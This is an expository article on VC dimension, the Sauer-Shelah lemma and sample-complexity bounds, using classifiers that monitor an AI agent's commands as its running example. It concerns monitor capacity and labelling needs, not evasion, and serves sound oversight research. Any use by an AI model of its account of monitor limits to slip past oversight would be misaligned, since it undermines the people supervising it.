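# VC dimension and the limits it sets on learned classifiers and monitors

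## What does the VC dimension measure?

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is a whole number (or infinity) that describes how flexible a family of yes/no classifiers is. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the theory behind it in Moscow in the 1960s. It is part of statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule fitted to examples will keep working on new cases. If the VC dimension is small, the family can sort inputs into yes and no in comparatively few ways, so a modest number of examples is enough to pick out a good classifier. A family with a large VC dimension can fit almost anything, including accidents of the sample, so a good fit means little unless there are many examples.

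People who supervise AI systems face this problem whenever they train a monitor. A monitor is a classifier that takes an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes while producing its answer) and returns a label such as "flag" or "pass". Developers seldom write the whole rule by hand. Instead, they label examples and let a training procedure choose the rule. How well the monitor's accuracy on those examples predicts its accuracy on new ones depends partly on which other rules the procedure could have chosen.

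### From one monitor to a class of monitors

In VC theory, a monitor is a function that maps each input to yes (flag) or no (pass). Two monitors that give the same output on every input count as the same function, even if one is a line of code and the other is a large neural network.

A design consists of an architecture and a decision about which parts of it training can change. Each setting of the changeable parts gives one function, and the set of these functions is the hypothesis class, written H. Suppose a separate model gives every command an AI agent issues a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and the monitor flags each command whose score is at least t. If training can change only the cut-off t, H contains one monitor for each value of t. If training can also change the scoring model, H is much larger, even though the finished monitor may behave exactly as before.

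The VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class H, not on how training picks a function from it, so it is the same for any two training methods that search the same class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sets up supervised learning with a distribution over labelled examples, a loss function (a rule for scoring mistakes) and a hypothesis class. Zhao argues that a theory of deep networks must describe more than the class, because the training dynamics also shape which function is learned.

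### Labellings and shattering

A labelling of a finite set of inputs assigns yes or no to each input, so n inputs have 2ⁿ labellings. Every monitor in H produces one of these labellings, and many monitors may produce the same one. For example, if two commands have scores 3 and 7, monitors with cut-offs of 4, 5 and 6.5 all pass the first and flag the second.

A class of classifiers H shatters a set of n inputs if, for each of the 2ⁿ ways to label them, some classifier in H produces that labelling. The VC dimension of H, written d, is the size of the largest set H shatters, or infinite if H shatters sets of every size. The definition doesn't depend on which labels are correct, because d measures what the class can express. A labelling that flags all the harmless commands and passes all the dangerous ones counts like any other.

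Proving that d equals some number k therefore takes two steps. The first is to find one set of k inputs that H shatters. The second is to show that every set of k + 1 inputs has a labelling that no member of H produces. Larger sets don't need checking, because a class that shatters a set also shatters each of its subsets.

**Thresholds on a line (d = 1).** The cut-off monitor above shatters the single score 3, since t = 2 flags it and t = 5 passes it. It cannot shatter any pair of different scores, because no cut-off flags the lower score and passes the higher one. For example, to flag 3 and pass 7, the cut-off would have to be at most 3 and also greater than 7.

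**Intervals (d = 2).** This monitor flags scores within a band from a to b, where both ends are learned. On the scores 3 and 7, the band from 2 to 4 flags only the 3, 6 to 8 flags only the 7, 2 to 8 flags both, and 4 to 6 flags neither, which covers all four labellings. With three scores, no band can flag the lowest and the highest without also flagging the one between them. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues extend the example in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* to monitors with up to s separate bands, for which d = 2s. Such a monitor can't produce every labelling of 2s + 1 scores, because flagging every other score, starting with the lowest, takes s + 1 bands. If the design sets no limit on the number of bands, d is infinite.

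**Half-planes (d = 3).** Suppose each input has two scores, x and y, and the monitor flags it when w₁x + w₂y ≥ t, where the two weights and the cut-off t are learned. The monitor then flags everything on one side of a straight line. It can label three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways. A line that misses the triangle flags none of the points or all of them, depending on which side is flagged. A line that cuts off one corner flags either that corner alone or the other two, which gives six more labellings across the three corners.

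The class cannot produce all 16 labellings of the corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1). Flagging (0,0) and (1,1) requires 0 ≥ t and w₁ + w₂ ≥ t, which add up to w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t. Passing the other two corners requires w₁ < t and w₂ < t, which add up to w₁ + w₂ < 2t, so no line can do both. The reverse labelling, which flags (1,0) and (0,1) and passes the other two, fails in the same way. Lines can produce the other 14 labellings. For a monitor, the reverse labelling is the rule "flag if exactly one of two warning signs is present", which no weighted sum of the two signs can express.

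No four points in the plane can be split in every possible way by a line, whether or not they form a square. If they form a quadrilateral with crossing diagonals, no line can flag both ends of one diagonal and pass both ends of the other, because the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the line. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line can separate that point from all three. Four points on a single line can be split in even fewer ways. More generally, Blumer and colleagues give n + 1 as the VC dimension of half-spaces in n dimensions. A monitor that compares a weighted sum of n numbers with a cut-off belongs to this class.

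### Some set, not every set

A VC dimension of 3 means that the class shatters some set of three inputs, but not necessarily every such set. For example, half-planes cannot shatter three points on a straight line, because no half-plane contains the middle point and excludes both ends.

Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes show more clearly that a class can shatter one set of points but not another of the same size. A monitor of this kind flags an input when both of the input's scores fall within learned ranges. Rectangles shatter four points arranged as a diamond (top, bottom, left and right), because pulling in one side leaves out just one point. They cannot shatter the four corners of an upright square, because any rectangle that contains two opposite corners also contains the other two. They cannot shatter any set of five points either. The smallest rectangle around five points has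 only four sides, so at least one point is not needed to hold a side in place, and any rectangle that contains the other four must also contain that one. The VC dimension d of rectangles is therefore 4, even though there are many sets of four points that they cannot shatter.

The VC dimension d describes the arrangement of inputs on which the class is most flexible. A guarantee based on d has to cover that arrangement, so it may be too pessimistic for the inputs a monitor receives in practice.

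### Why it is not a count of parameters

In the examples so far, d equals the number of parameters fitted in training: one for a cut-off, two for a band, three for a line and four for a rectangle. This holds for these simple shapes but not in general. A monitor that flags scores of at least a + b + c has three adjustable parameters, but its VC dimension is 1, the same as that of a plain threshold.

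The standard example in the other direction is a family of sine waves. Each monitor flags an input x when sin(θx) is positive, and θ is the only parameter. Increasing θ makes the wave oscillate faster, and the right θ can produce any pattern of flags on suitably chosen inputs. For example, suppose we want to flag 0.1 and 0.001 but not 0.01. Setting θ = 101π gives the products 10.1π for 0.1, 1.01π for 0.01 and 0.101π for 0.001. The sine is positive at 10.1π, which is just past five full turns, negative at 1.01π, which is just past half a turn, and positive at 0.101π.

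The choice of 101 follows a general rule. If inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, then θ is π plus 10ⁱπ for every input i that the monitor should pass. At any given input, the terms for earlier inputs are too small to change the sign of the sine, the terms for later inputs add whole turns, and the input's own term, if present, adds the half-turn that makes the sine negative. This works for a list of any length, so the one-parameter family has infinite VC dimension.

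The construction requires θ to have unlimited precision. A class needs at least 2ᵈ members to shatter d inputs, so the VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, as Blumer and colleagues observe. If a computer stores θ in 32 bits, there are at most 2³² sine monitors, and d is at most 32. The VC dimension can be well below the logarithm. For example, a class on 1,000 inputs might contain one rule that flags nothing and, for each input, one rule that flags only that input. The logarithm of its size, 1,001, is just under 10, but d = 1 because no rule flags two inputs at once.

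### Error, confidence and where the examples come from

The true error of a monitor is the probability that it returns the wrong verdict on a fresh input from the distribution it meets in use. Its training error is the fraction of the training examples that it gets wrong. Developers can compute the training error, but they need to know the true error. Learning theory links the two using two tolerances, ε and δ. The largest true error that the developers will accept is ε, and δ is the largest probability they will accept that the procedure produces a monitor with a true error above ε because the training sample was unrepresentative.

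Blumer and colleagues illustrate both with the concept of a man of "medium build", which they define as a weight of 150 to 185 pounds and a height of 5'4" to 6'0". The learner does not know these limits. It receives the measurements of randomly chosen men, each with the correct label, and returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the men of medium build in the sample. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so it misclassifies only men who fall in the margin between the two. Suppose a strip runs along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to hold a probability of ε/4. If the sample has at least one man in each strip, the learned rectangle reaches into all four, and the margin holds a probability of less than ε. The procedure can fail only if some strip contains no one from the sample, and with enough examples the chance of that drops below δ. The argument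 holds for any distribution of heights and weights.

The theory assumes that each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which can be unknown, and that the monitor will be used on data from that same distribution. Fifty near-copies of one transcript are not independent, and examples from last year's users may not follow this year's distribution.

The founders of the theory adopted the assumption because their first version of the problem, which lacked it, did not give the result they wanted. Chervonenkis (2015), in *Chervonenkis's Recollections*, describes the problem as he and Vapnik first set it in autumn 1962, without probability. A teacher uses one of N known rules, and the learner strikes out every rule that disagrees with the teacher's labels. They hoped that about log N well-chosen examples would leave only the true rule. The class of 1,001 rules above is an instance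 of the counterexample they found. If the true rule flags nothing, each example eliminates only one other rule, so the teacher has to show all 1,000 inputs. In March 1963 they changed the problem so that examples came at random from an unknown source and the learner could keep any rule that was nearly right on inputs from that same source. The logarithmic estimate then followed easily. Under this weaker requirement, a monitor may satisfy the guarantee and still be wrong on every input of some rare kind, provided that all its mistakes together have probability at most ε.

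Training error can be misleading even when the examples are random. The law of large numbers implies that if a monitor is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its error rate on a large sample will be close to its true error. Training breaks that condition because it uses the data to pick the monitor that did best. A monitor with a true error of 10% has about a 12% chance of making no mistakes on 20 independent examples. If the class contains a thousand such monitors, about 120 of them should have a perfect record, and training could pick any of those. Chervonenkis recalls a heated argument in the summer of 1965 with a colleague who held that an estimate good for any one rule must be good for all of them. Chervonenkis replied that the chance of meeting a syphilitic at random in Moscow is tiny, but much greater in a Moscow venereal clinic, and that looking for the best decision rule is like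 a trip to the clinic.

Most classes of interest have infinitely many members, so we can't compare them by counting monitors. On a finite sample, though, only the labellings a class can produce matter, and an infinite class may produce few of them. At the other extreme, a class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labelling of them. Suppose H shatters ten inputs and the developers have labels for six. For each of the 16 ways of labelling the other four, H contains a monitor that labels them that way and is perfect on the six, so a perfect fit to the six gives no information about the other four. A class of VC dimension d shatters some set of d inputs but no larger set.

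### Origins of the theory

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted their main results by July 1966 and announced them in a three-page note, *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1968). As *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) points out, the note already gives the construction of learning algorithms as its motive, but it does not yet spell out the quantity now called the VC dimension. It uses the growth function, the largest number of labellings a class can produce on a given number of inputs. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) provides full proofs and gives conditions under which observed frequencies approach true probabilities for all events in a class at once. Computer scientists came to the subject separately. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) defined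 learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming. He asked for an algorithm that, whatever the distribution of examples, finds a nearly correct program with high probability in a feasible (polynomial) number of steps. This became known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. In 1989 Blumer and colleagues joined the two lines of work. They proved that, under a mild technical condition and ignoring computing time, a class is learnable to any ε and δ, with a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

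## How many different labellings can a bounded classifier produce?

A finite VC dimension makes a class learnable because it limits how many labellings the class can produce on a large set of inputs. By definition, a class of VC dimension d cannot produce all the labellings of a set of more than d inputs. When the set is much larger than d, the class can produce only a small fraction of them.

### The growth function and its limit

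The growth function of a class H, written Π(n), is the largest number of different labellings that members of H produce on any one set of n inputs. Members that agree on all n inputs produce the same labelling, so they count once.

A cut-off monitor flags every score above a threshold, so it can label n different scores in n + 1 ways, from flagging none to flagging all. A monitor that flags a band of scores can pick out any run of neighbouring scores, or none, which gives n(n + 1)/2 + 1 labellings. For 20 scores, the cut-off monitor has 21 labellings and the band monitor has 211. The sine-wave monitors have infinite VC dimension, so their growth function is 2ⁿ for every n.

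The Sauer-Shelah lemma gives a limit for every class of VC dimension d. Write C(n,i) for the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. Then

Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d).

When n is at least d, this sum is at most (en/d)ᵈ, where e is about 2.718. Because d/n is at most 1, multiplying the sum by (d/n)ᵈ gives at most the sum of C(n,i)(d/n)ⁱ over i from 0 to d. Extending that sum to i = n adds only nonnegative terms and gives (1 + d/n)ⁿ, which is at most eᵈ. Dividing by (d/n)ᵈ gives the bound.

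So for fixed d, the growth function rises no faster than a polynomial in n, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each new input. The table compares the two for d = 3.

| Inputs (n) | Conceivable labellings (2ⁿ) | Most that a class with d = 3 can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 10,701 |

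A class with VC dimension d = 10 can label n = 100 points in at most about 2 × 10¹³ ways, out of roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings. The simpler formula (en/d)ᵈ gives a looser bound of 2.2 × 10¹⁴, about eleven times as high.

The growth function Π(n) equals 2ⁿ for every n if the VC dimension d is infinite, and is bounded by a polynomial in n if d is finite, so no growth function has a rate of growth between polynomial and exponential.

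The class of all monitors that flag at most d inputs has VC dimension d, because it can label any d inputs in every way but can never flag d + 1. It reaches the lemma's limit exactly, since the sum in the lemma is also the number of ways to flag at most d inputs out of n. Cut-offs and bands reach the limit too. A tighter limit would therefore require assuming more about the class than its VC dimension.

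### Why the lemma is true

Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, prove the lemma by induction, assuming that it holds for smaller cases and then adding one input. Suppose H labels n inputs, and let A be the number of different labellings it produces on the first n − 1. Each of these extends to the last input in one way if every member of H that produces it gives that input the same label, and in two ways otherwise. If B of them extend in two ways, H produces A + B labellings of all n inputs.

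The lemma for n − 1 inputs bounds A by C(n−1,0) + … + C(n−1,d). To bound B, suppose the labellings that extend both ways shatter some set T of the first n − 1 inputs. Then H shatters T together with the last input, since every pattern on T occurs with either label on that input. H shatters no set of more than d inputs, so T contains at most d − 1 inputs. The lemma for VC dimension d − 1 then bounds B by C(n−1,0) + … + C(n−1,d−1).

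Any choice of i inputs out of n either leaves out the last input or includes it, so C(n−1,i) + C(n−1,i−1) = C(n,i). Adding the two bounds term by term therefore gives C(n,0) + … + C(n,d), as required. The induction starts from the cases n = 0 and d = 0. With no inputs there is only the empty labelling, and when d = 0 all classifiers in the class agree on every input, so there is also just one labelling.

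The band monitor on three scores illustrates the count. It produces seven of the eight labellings, missing only the one that flags both ends and passes the middle. On the first two scores it produces all four labellings, so A = 4. Three of these can be extended to the third score in both ways. The fourth flags the first score and passes the second, so no band that produces it can also flag the third. Therefore B = 3, and A + B = 7.

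Patkós, in *Extremal Combinatorics*, gives a different proof, which Noga Alon and Péter Frankl found independently. It also explains why the limit equals the number of ways to flag at most d inputs. We choose one input and, in each labelling that flags it, change that flag to a pass unless the resulting labelling is already in the collection. This keeps the number of labellings the same and cannot make the collection shatter any new set. If a set excludes the chosen input, the verdicts on it have not changed. If a set includes the chosen input and is shattered after the change, every labelling that still flags that input kept its flag because the version with a pass was already there. Both versions were therefore in the original collection, so it already shattered the set.

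We repeat this step for every input until nothing changes. The process must end, because each change removes a flag. In the final collection, removing flags from any labelling gives another labelling in the collection. If a labelling had d + 1 flags, the collection would therefore also contain every other pattern on those d + 1 inputs, and so would shatter them. So every labelling has at most d flags. In the band example, one step on the middle score is enough. It turns "flag all three" into "flag both ends", which leaves exactly the seven labellings with at most two flags.

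The lemma has several names because several people reached it for different reasons. Bottou traces the history in *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a version in 1971 whose sum has one more term than necessary. Norbert Sauer published the sharp form in 1972, in answer to a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős. That same year, Saharon Shelah needed the result for mathematical logic. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) recounts that Shelah credited Micha Perles with an unpublished proof, which is why some authors add Perles to the name.

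### The exact count for linear monitors

For monitors that compare a weighted sum with a cut-off, there is an exact count, and it is older than the lemma. Thomas Cover gave it in his doctoral thesis in 1964. Let w be the number of free weights, including the cut-off, so that a line in the plane has w = 3. The count requires the inputs to be in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line. The number of labellings is then

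2 × [C(n−1,0) + C(n−1,1) + … + C(n−1,w−1)].

For four points in the plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings, which matches the count for the corners of a square. The lemma's upper bound, with d = 3, is 15.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. A labelling of the existing points extends in both ways if some boundary that produces it can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Otherwise it extends in only one way. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one free weight, so the number of labellings that extend in both ways is the count for w − 1 weights. This is the same division into A and B as in the induction, except that here B is known exactly.

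At n = 2w, the bracket contains half the terms from C(2w−1,0) to C(2w−1,2w−1). These terms are symmetric, so the bracket is half their total, and the class can produce exactly half of all labellings. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) defines the capacity of a linear classifier as the number of inputs per weight at which this happens, which is 2.

The VC dimension of this class is w, so the first labellings become impossible at w + 1 inputs, but most remain possible well beyond that. With 100 free weights, the class produces all labellings of 100 inputs in general position and all but two of the 2¹⁰¹ labellings of 101. It still produces more than 99.99% at 150 inputs and half at 200, but only about three in a billion at 300. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves more generally that, at any fixed ratio of inputs to dimensions above 2, the proportion of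 labellings a linear classifier can produce shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. A monitor with 100 weights could fit almost any labelling of 150 examples, so a perfect fit to them is poor evidence that it has found a real pattern.

Real inputs often have regularities that break the assumption of general position. Four points on a straight line allow only eight labellings, because a separating line can cut the row in only one place. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that inputs outside general position always allow fewer labellings, and that the exact number is harder to find.

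A monitor that reads ten yes/no warning signs has 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for classifying them. At most 2¹⁰⁰ of those rules can be based on weighted sums of the signs, according to a bound that Blumer and colleagues quote.

### Corrections, exceptions and the labelling that matters

Suppose reviewers read 100 transcripts, overturn some of a monitor's verdicts and retrain it to match. A class with d = 10 cannot shatter the 100 transcripts, so for some combinations of corrections no monitor in the class matches all 100 verdicts. Even a single correction can be impossible, as when a band monitor that flags scores of 3, 5 and 7 is retrained to pass the 5 and still flag the other two.

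Developers can get around this limit by adding a list of up to s inputs on which the system reverses the monitor's verdict. This creates a larger class, whose growth function is at most the original Π(n) times the number of ways to choose up to s of the n inputs, because each labelling comes from one monitor and one list. A longer list lets the system fit more labellings. If the list can be any length and there are infinitely many possible inputs, the new class has infinite VC dimension. The system can then satisfy every correction, but its success on the corrected transcripts is no longer evidence of how it will do on the next one.

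The lemma limits the number of labellings without identifying which ones are missing. For example, one class of monitors might flag every score above a cut-off, and another every score below one. On 20 different scores, each class produces 21 labellings, but they share only "flag all" and "flag none". If the dangerous commands are exactly those with high scores, only the first class contains the right labelling.

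The proportion of labellings that a class can produce does not measure how useful the class is. The cut-off monitor can produce only 21 of the 1,048,576 labellings of 20 scores, but the developers may need only one of those 21. Most of the labellings it cannot produce are haphazard patterns that no sensible policy would require. Lines in the plane can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of a square's corners, but the developers may need one of the other two.

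A class may also produce far fewer labellings than the lemma permits. Suppose a monitor can flag any combination of ten particular commands but passes everything else. Its VC dimension is 10, so the lemma permits about 2 × 10¹³ labellings of 100 inputs, but the class produces at most 1,024.

### Several monitors joined together

Developers often run several monitors on the same input and combine their verdicts. They may flag the input if any monitor does (OR), if all do (AND), or if most do (a vote). Suppose there are k monitors, all from one class with VC dimension d and growth function Π. On n given inputs, each monitor produces one of at most Π(n) labellings. These k labellings and the combining rule determine the final verdicts, so the whole system can produce at most Π(n)ᵏ labellings. If the monitors come from different classes, the limit is the product of their growth functions.

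This also limits the VC dimension of the combined system. If the system shatters n inputs, where n is at least d, then 2ⁿ is at most (en/d)ᵈᵏ, so n is at most dk × log₂(en/d). The logarithm grows slowly, so this inequality fails for large n. It already fails at n = 2dk × log₂(3k), so the VC dimension must be smaller than that. *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) attributes this bound, for monitors joined by OR, to Blumer and colleagues. For five monitors with d = 10, the bound gives a VC dimension of at most 390, and solving the inequality directly lowers that to 322.

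The general bound can be far too high. If each monitor flags one band of scores, k monitors joined by OR have a VC dimension of exactly 2k, without the bound's logarithmic factor. For k half-planes joined by OR, the VC dimension is exactly 2k + 1, so it is 11 for five half-planes, while the general bound gives 117.

*Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa, 2018) proved that in four or more dimensions, joining k linear monitors by OR or AND can raise the VC dimension in proportion to dk × log k. Researchers had long expected the log k factor to be unnecessary for linear monitors in any number of dimensions, and several papers wrongly relied on this. The proof starts from an arrangement of boxes in which, for any selection of the boxes, at most k points are enough to hit every selected box and miss all the others. It converts each box into a new point and each of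 the k original points into a half-space, so that the half-space contains the new point exactly when the box contained the original one. For any selection of the new points, k linear monitors joined by OR can then flag exactly those points, so they shatter the whole set.

The result extends to monitors that flag an input when it is close to one of k reference examples. Each reference example defines a ball, and balls can shatter any set that half-spaces can. *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* uses this to show that the logarithm is unavoidable for unions of balls.

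If training also chooses the combining rule, the rule adds its own flexibility. *Boosting Simple Learners* (2020) bounds the VC dimension of the whole system by the sum of the VC dimensions of the k monitor classes and the class of combining rules, multiplied by a factor that grows like log k. A weighted vote with learned weights is a linear monitor whose inputs are the k verdicts, so its VC dimension is at most k + 1. If the k monitors are fixed in advance and training adjusts only the weights, the VC dimension of the whole system is also at most k + 1.

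### Monitors with more than two verdicts

Some monitors choose among several verdicts, such as "pass", "flag" and "block". With q verdicts there are qⁿ ways to label n inputs, and shattering needs a new definition. Balas Natarajan proposed one in the 1980s. A class shatters a set of inputs if we can pick two different verdicts for each input so that the class produces every labelling that gives each input one of its two verdicts. The pair can differ between inputs. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters this way, and for q = 2 it equals the VC dimension.

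The lemma has a counterpart for the Natarajan dimension. If this dimension is d, the class produces at most the sum, for i from 0 to d, of C(n,i) × C(q,2)ⁱ labellings, where C(q,2) is the number of pairs of verdicts. With two verdicts, C(q,2) is 1 and the formula is the original lemma. With more than two, the bound is higher than necessary.

*An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* replaces C(q,2) with q − 1, which is 9 instead of 45 for ten verdicts. The new bound uses the Daniely-Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension instead of the Natarajan dimension. A set of inputs counts towards the DS dimension if the class can produce a finite collection of labellings of it in which, for every labelling and every input, another labelling in the collection differs on that input alone. The collection need not include every combination of two picks. Any set that the class shatters in Natarajan's sense has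 such a collection, so the DS dimension is never smaller than the Natarajan dimension.

The DS dimension can be larger than the Natarajan dimension, as an example adapted from the paper shows. Suppose the classifiers in a class can give two commands only these six pairs of verdicts: pass-pass, flag-pass, flag-flag, block-flag, block-block and pass-block. From each pair, we can change either verdict alone and reach another pair on the list, so the DS dimension is 2. But if we choose any two verdicts for each command, at least one of the four possible combinations is missing from the list, so the Natarajan dimension is only 1. With d = 1, the new formula would allow only five labellings, but six exist, so the formula does not hold for the Natarajan dimension. With the DS dimension, d = 2, it allows nine. The older bound allows seven, which is closer to the actual six, so the new bound is not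 lower for every class.

The new bound is still the best possible in terms of the DS dimension. A monitor that passes all but at most d inputs, and can give those any verdict, produces exactly as many labellings as the bound allows. With three verdicts, d = 3 and n = 20, that is 9,921 labellings out of about 3.5 billion. The proof uses algebra instead of the counting arguments above. It treats each labelling as a list of n numbers and constructs a polynomial for each one that equals 1 on that labelling and 0 on all the others in the class. These polynomials are linearly independent, and each is a linear combination of the same set of basic terms. The number of terms equals the bound, so the number of labellings cannot exceed it.

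The choice between the Natarajan and DS dimensions matters most when the number of possible verdicts is unlimited. Natarajan showed that his dimension determines whether a class is learnable when that number is bounded. Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that it does not when the number is unbounded, and that the DS dimension determines learnability in both cases. For a monitor with a small number q of possible verdicts, the DS dimension exceeds the Natarajan dimension by at most a factor proportional to log q, so if one is finite, the other is too.

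## How many labelled examples does a monitor need?

The growth function counts the labellings a class can produce. To turn that count into a number of training examples, we also need the chance that a bad monitor looks good on a random sample. The calculation is simplest when the class is finite.

### A finite class

Suppose H has finitely many members and one of them makes no errors, which is the realizable case. Training returns some member that agrees with all n examples. A monitor whose true error exceeds ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets n independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. H has at most |H| bad monitors, so the chance that any of them fits all n examples is at most |H| × e^(−εn).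 This is no more than δ when

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The version space is the set of monitors in H that agree with every example seen. With this many examples, the version space has probability at least 1 − δ of containing only monitors with true error at most ε. When it does, training can return any of them.

In the earlier example of a thousand monitors with a true error of 10%, about 120 should have a perfect record after 20 examples. For |H| = 1,000, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula gives 100 examples, after which the expected number of monitors with a perfect record is 0.03.

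The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, so even a very large class can require only a few thousand. There are about 4.3 billion sine-wave monitors with θ stored in 32 bits, yet 2,518 examples are enough for ε = 1% and δ = 5%. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰ linear monitors on ten yes/no warning signs, and 7,232 examples are enough at the same ε and δ. At ε = 1%, doubling the size of the class adds about 69 examples, and lowering δ from 5% to one in a million adds 1,082. Improving accuracy has a larger effect, because halving ε doubles the number of examples required.

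### When no member is perfect

Often no monitor in the class H matches all the labels. The right rule may be too complicated for the class, or two reviewers may label the same transcript differently. In this situation, called the agnostic case, the aim is to find a monitor that does nearly as well as the best one in H. A single mistake no longer rules a monitor out, so developers must estimate and compare error rates.

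For one monitor fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that its training error differs from its true error by more than ε. That chance is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Zhao applies the union bound to all members of a finite class and obtains

n ≥ (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²).

With this many examples, the training error of every member, including whichever monitor training picks, is within ε of its true error with probability at least 1 − δ. This property is called uniform convergence. The member with the lowest training error then has a true error at most 2ε above the best member's, because each of the two training errors can be off by ε.

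For 1,000 monitors, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, uniform convergence requires about 53,000 examples, compared with 991 in the realizable case. The difference arises because the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The average of n random outcomes typically fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so estimating it ten times more precisely requires a hundred times as many examples.

### The ghost sample

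If H is infinite, so is ln|H|, and the union bound over its members gives no useful bound on error. Counting labellings of the training sample isn't enough by itself, because monitors that agree on every training example can have very different true errors on inputs outside the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by imagining a second sample of n examples from the same source. This "ghost sample" exists only in the proof, where it stands in for the unknown distribution.

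Suppose, in the realizable case, that some monitor fits the training sample perfectly but has a true error above ε. We expect it to make more than εn mistakes on the ghost sample, and if n is at least 8/ε, it makes at least εn/2 with probability at least 1/2. So the chance that such a monitor exists is at most twice the chance that some monitor makes no mistakes on the training sample and at least εn/2 on the ghost sample.

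A lopsided result depends only on 2n inputs, and on those the class produces at most Π(2n) labellings. We can therefore imagine drawing all 2n examples first and then dividing them at random into two halves. If a labelling contains m mistakes, the chance that all m fall in the ghost half is at most 1/2ᵐ. Here m is at least εn/2, so the union bound over labellings gives

chance that a bad monitor fits the training sample ≤ 2 × Π(2n) × 2^(−εn/2).

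By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, Π(2n) is at most (2en/d)ᵈ when 2n is at least d. This bound grows polynomially in n while the last factor shrinks exponentially, so the product falls below δ when n is of the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. For d = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the running example from here on, solving the inequality numerically gives about 29,000 examples.

Zhao treats the agnostic case by pairing each training example with a ghost example and tossing a fair coin to decide which of the two counts as training. For any one labelling, the probability that the two halves differ in error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2), and the union bound again covers at most Π(2n) labellings. This gives a sample size of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε². According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), Michel Talagrand's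 1994 work removed the factor ln(1/ε) from the agnostic rate. His method, called chaining, uses the fact that monitors which nearly agree have nearly the same estimation error.

### What no learner can avoid

A shattered set shows how far any training method could reduce these numbers. Suppose H shatters d inputs. One has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally, which requires ε to be at most 1/8. A fair coin toss decides the correct label of each input. Some member of H matches the labels however the coins land, so this is a realizable case. But the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the others, so it gets each unseen input wrong with probability 1/2.

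With n = (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, an average of (d − 1)/4 fall on the rare inputs, leaving at least three quarters of those inputs unseen on average. The learner's expected error is therefore at least 3/4 × 1/2 × 8ε = 3ε. This is an average over the coin tosses, so at least one labelling gives an expected error of 3ε or more. Mistakes on rare inputs contribute at most 8ε to the error, so for the average to reach 3ε, the error must exceed ε with probability at least 2/7.

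*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) cites a lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples from a 1989 paper by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, and another of ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ) from Blumer and colleagues. The second bound comes from two monitors that disagree only on inputs with a total probability just above ε. If none of the n examples falls there, which has a probability of about (1 − ε)ⁿ, the learner can't tell which monitor is right. In the running case, the first bound, which comes from the shattered set, requires more than 28 examples, and the second, which comes from the confidence requirement, requires 297. No learner can give the guarantee with fewer than 297 examples, but 29,000 are enough for any learner that fits the data, whichever class of VC dimension 10 it uses.

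The no-free-lunch theorem states that, averaged over all possible labellings, no learner does better than guessing on inputs it hasn't seen. The proof above applies this theorem to a shattered set to find how many examples are needed. If d is infinite, H shatters some set of 2n inputs for every n. When all 2n are equally likely, n examples leave at least half of them unseen, so for some labelling the expected error is at least 1/4. So no finite number of examples is enough for every distribution. If d is finite, any set that H can label in every possible way contains at most d inputs, and the learner can eventually see nearly all of it.

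In the agnostic case, the labels on the shattered set can be random, as if each point had its own coin, biased slightly towards "flag" or "pass". If the bias is of size ε, it takes about 1/ε² tosses to find its direction. With d such coins, the learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples, which matches Talagrand's upper bound.

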